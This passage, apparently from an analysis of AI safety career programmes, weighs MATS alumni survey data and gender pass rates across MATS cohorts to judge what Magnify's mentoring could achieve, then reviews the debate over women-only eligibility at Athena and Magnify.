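| MAGIS | Career mentoring in AI safety | About six meetings in three months | Mentees seeking a next career step | About six meetings per pair |
| Athena | Research mentoring for women | Ten weeks and a one-week retreat (2025) | Women with an interest in technical research | Some 2024 fellows went on to MATS |
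| MATS | Research training in AI safety | A summer, for the 2026 cohort | About 120 offers to 2,200 applicants | Most alumni who answered a survey work in AI safety |

The MATS result comes from a survey that 123 alumni answered in the third quarter of 2025. In MATS's breakdown of 106 of them by cohort, about 95% worked at an AI safety organisation and about 81% at a frontier lab, meaning a company that builds the most advanced AI. At least three-quarters of these respondents would have to be in both groups. Someone on a lab's safety team might reasonably count twice, but an overlap that large looks like a mistake in how the answers were categorised. The accompanying commentary gives a lower and vaguer range for safety organisations, from 50% to over 80%.

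MATS also warns that the survey attracted its more engaged and successful alumni. For example, only four respondents had last taken part in the spring 2024 extension, and all four had since published research. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that the extension had 36 scholars, 75% of whom had published something. Four people are too few to prove a bias, but the difference is consistent with MATS's warning.

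Even an accurate figure for MATS would be a poor benchmark for Magnify, because MATS chooses people who can already do research or nearly can, and many of them would have found safety jobs without it. Athena had the same problem in judging its effect on its own fellows. When its founder, Claire Short, sought money for a second round, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda asked how much difference the programme had made, since fellows who went on to MATS might have got in anyway. Short replied in the comments on Athena's funding page that she had not asked fellows this directly. The closest question was whether they expected Athena to give them advantages they couldn't find elsewhere. Ten of the 12 who answered said yes, which is encouraging but only shows what they expected.

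The alumni survey is a better guide to what a Magnify mentor could contribute. When MATS asked alumni how the program had helped them, 32 people cited better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A Magnify mentor can make introductions, but six conversations will not teach someone to run experiments, and a mentor who has never seen a mentee's research cannot say much about it in a reference.

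Magnify is more likely to help earlier, when someone is wondering whether to try AI safety. A mentor might tell her about Athena or MATS and persuade her to apply. If she later got a job, Magnify and the training programme could each count her as a success, so a funder who added up both programmes' figures would count her twice.

### Where the gender gap arises

Mentoring people before they apply could matter a good deal if the shortage of women arises before that point, and MATS has data on this. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* compares the shares of men and women whom mentors judged good enough. The analysis has no named author, but MATS staff presumably produced it, since it draws on MATS's application records and makes recommendations for the next cohort.

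| Cohort | Men who passed | Women who passed | Women's share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 31 of 377 (8.2%) | 14 of 126 (11.1%) | 24% |
| 8.0 | 42 of 597 (7.0%) | 12 of 228 (5.3%) | 27% |
| 9.0 | 45 of 484 (9.3%) | 21 of 205 (10.2%) | 29% |
| 10.0 (summer 2026) | 76 of 918 (8.3%) | 30 of 430 (7.0%) | 31% |

Women passed at a higher rate than men in two cohorts and at a lower rate in the other two. Over all four, 8.2% of men and 7.8% of women passed. With numbers this small, the underlying rate for women could plausibly be anywhere from about two percentage points below the men's to slightly above it. Among non-binary applicants, 10% passed, but there were only 70 of them.

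The difference in applications is much larger. In the 2026 cohort, 46 more men than women passed. If women had passed at the men's rate, about six more women would have passed. If as many women as men had applied and the women's pass rate had stayed at 7%, 34 more would have passed. Most of the gap in this cohort therefore came from fewer women applying.

The table has two large limitations. It covers only about 59% of applicants, based on the totals in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, because MATS doesn't know the gender of the rest. If women were more willing than men to state their gender, their true share was lower than the table shows. Passing the bar also doesn't guarantee an offer, and for cohorts 7.0 and 8.0 MATS had to estimate who passed from other records.

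Similar pass rates also don't prove that the selection was fair. If only the most confident and best-qualified women apply, they should pass more often than men, so an equal rate could mean the selection was biased against them. It could also mean a bias in their favour if the women who apply have less experience on average. MATS would have to compare men and women with similar qualifications to find out whether there was a bias.

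Given these figures, encouraging more women to apply seems a sensible aim for Magnify, and several early mentees credited the programme with giving them the confidence to apply for jobs. But women may be missing from the applicants for reasons a mentor can't do much about, such as having studied a different subject at university. The data also come from a single fellowship that mostly trains researchers, so the gap may be different in AI policy.

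The effect would in any case be modest. Suppose Magnify persuaded 20 women a year, a tenth of its mentees, to apply to MATS who would not have done so otherwise. At the usual rate, one or two would be accepted. That might still be worthwhile for a programme as cheap as Magnify, particularly if some of the others found different routes into the field.

### The dispute over eligibility

One reader of the announcement immediately objected to Epoch and FRI's rules on who could apply, calling "everyone but cis men" (men who are not trans) "a pretty vile policy". The reader did not elaborate, but one could argue that a man who is keen on forecasting and knows nobody in the field needs a mentor as much as a woman in the same position, even if other men are well connected, and that the rules exclude him for something he did not choose. Epoch did not give a reason for the restriction in its announcement.

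Short gave reasons for Athena's focus on women. She described AI alignment as a male-dominated field whose culture can be very unwelcoming to women, and she wanted newcomers to see that plenty of women already work in it. When she launched the programme in 2023, she also cited research on the benefits of having more women in science and public life.

A reader of *Announcing Athena* looked up its four sources and found them weak. One studied a single group project by seven women. Another followed 74 women on a science programme and relied mostly on their own favourable reviews. Neither study had a control group. The other two sources were a magazine article and a web page quoting Oxfam. The article's examples included male scientists who had neglected the effects of drugs on women, which has little bearing on technical AI work. The reader would have accepted a plainer argument, that some women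 like women-only programmes and offering one would help with recruitment.

Short replied that she regretted emphasizing the papers so much. She had based Athena mainly on interviews with women in alignment and in EA, and wanted to keep qualified women who might otherwise leave. Another reader suggested a simpler case for Athena, that "we need everyone we can get". If many capable people stay away because they feel unwelcome, the field loses their work, whether or not mixed teams do better research.

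This is a better argument than the one from the studies, but it applies to capable men too. It justifies a restricted programme only if that programme attracts or keeps people whom an open one would lose. The MATS figures are consistent with either view. At least 430 women applied to MATS, an open programme, in 2026, so many women do not need a separate one, but more than twice as many men applied. Asking women who considered MATS and decided against it would be more informative than asking Athena's fellows, who had already chosen a programme for women.

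How much the restriction disadvantages the men it excludes depends on what else they can apply for. Men who can't join Athena can apply for one of about 120 places at MATS, while Athena's first round had only 13. Magnify has partly addressed the objection by opening some of its rounds to men from other underrepresented groups, but other men still can't apply, even if they have few contacts.
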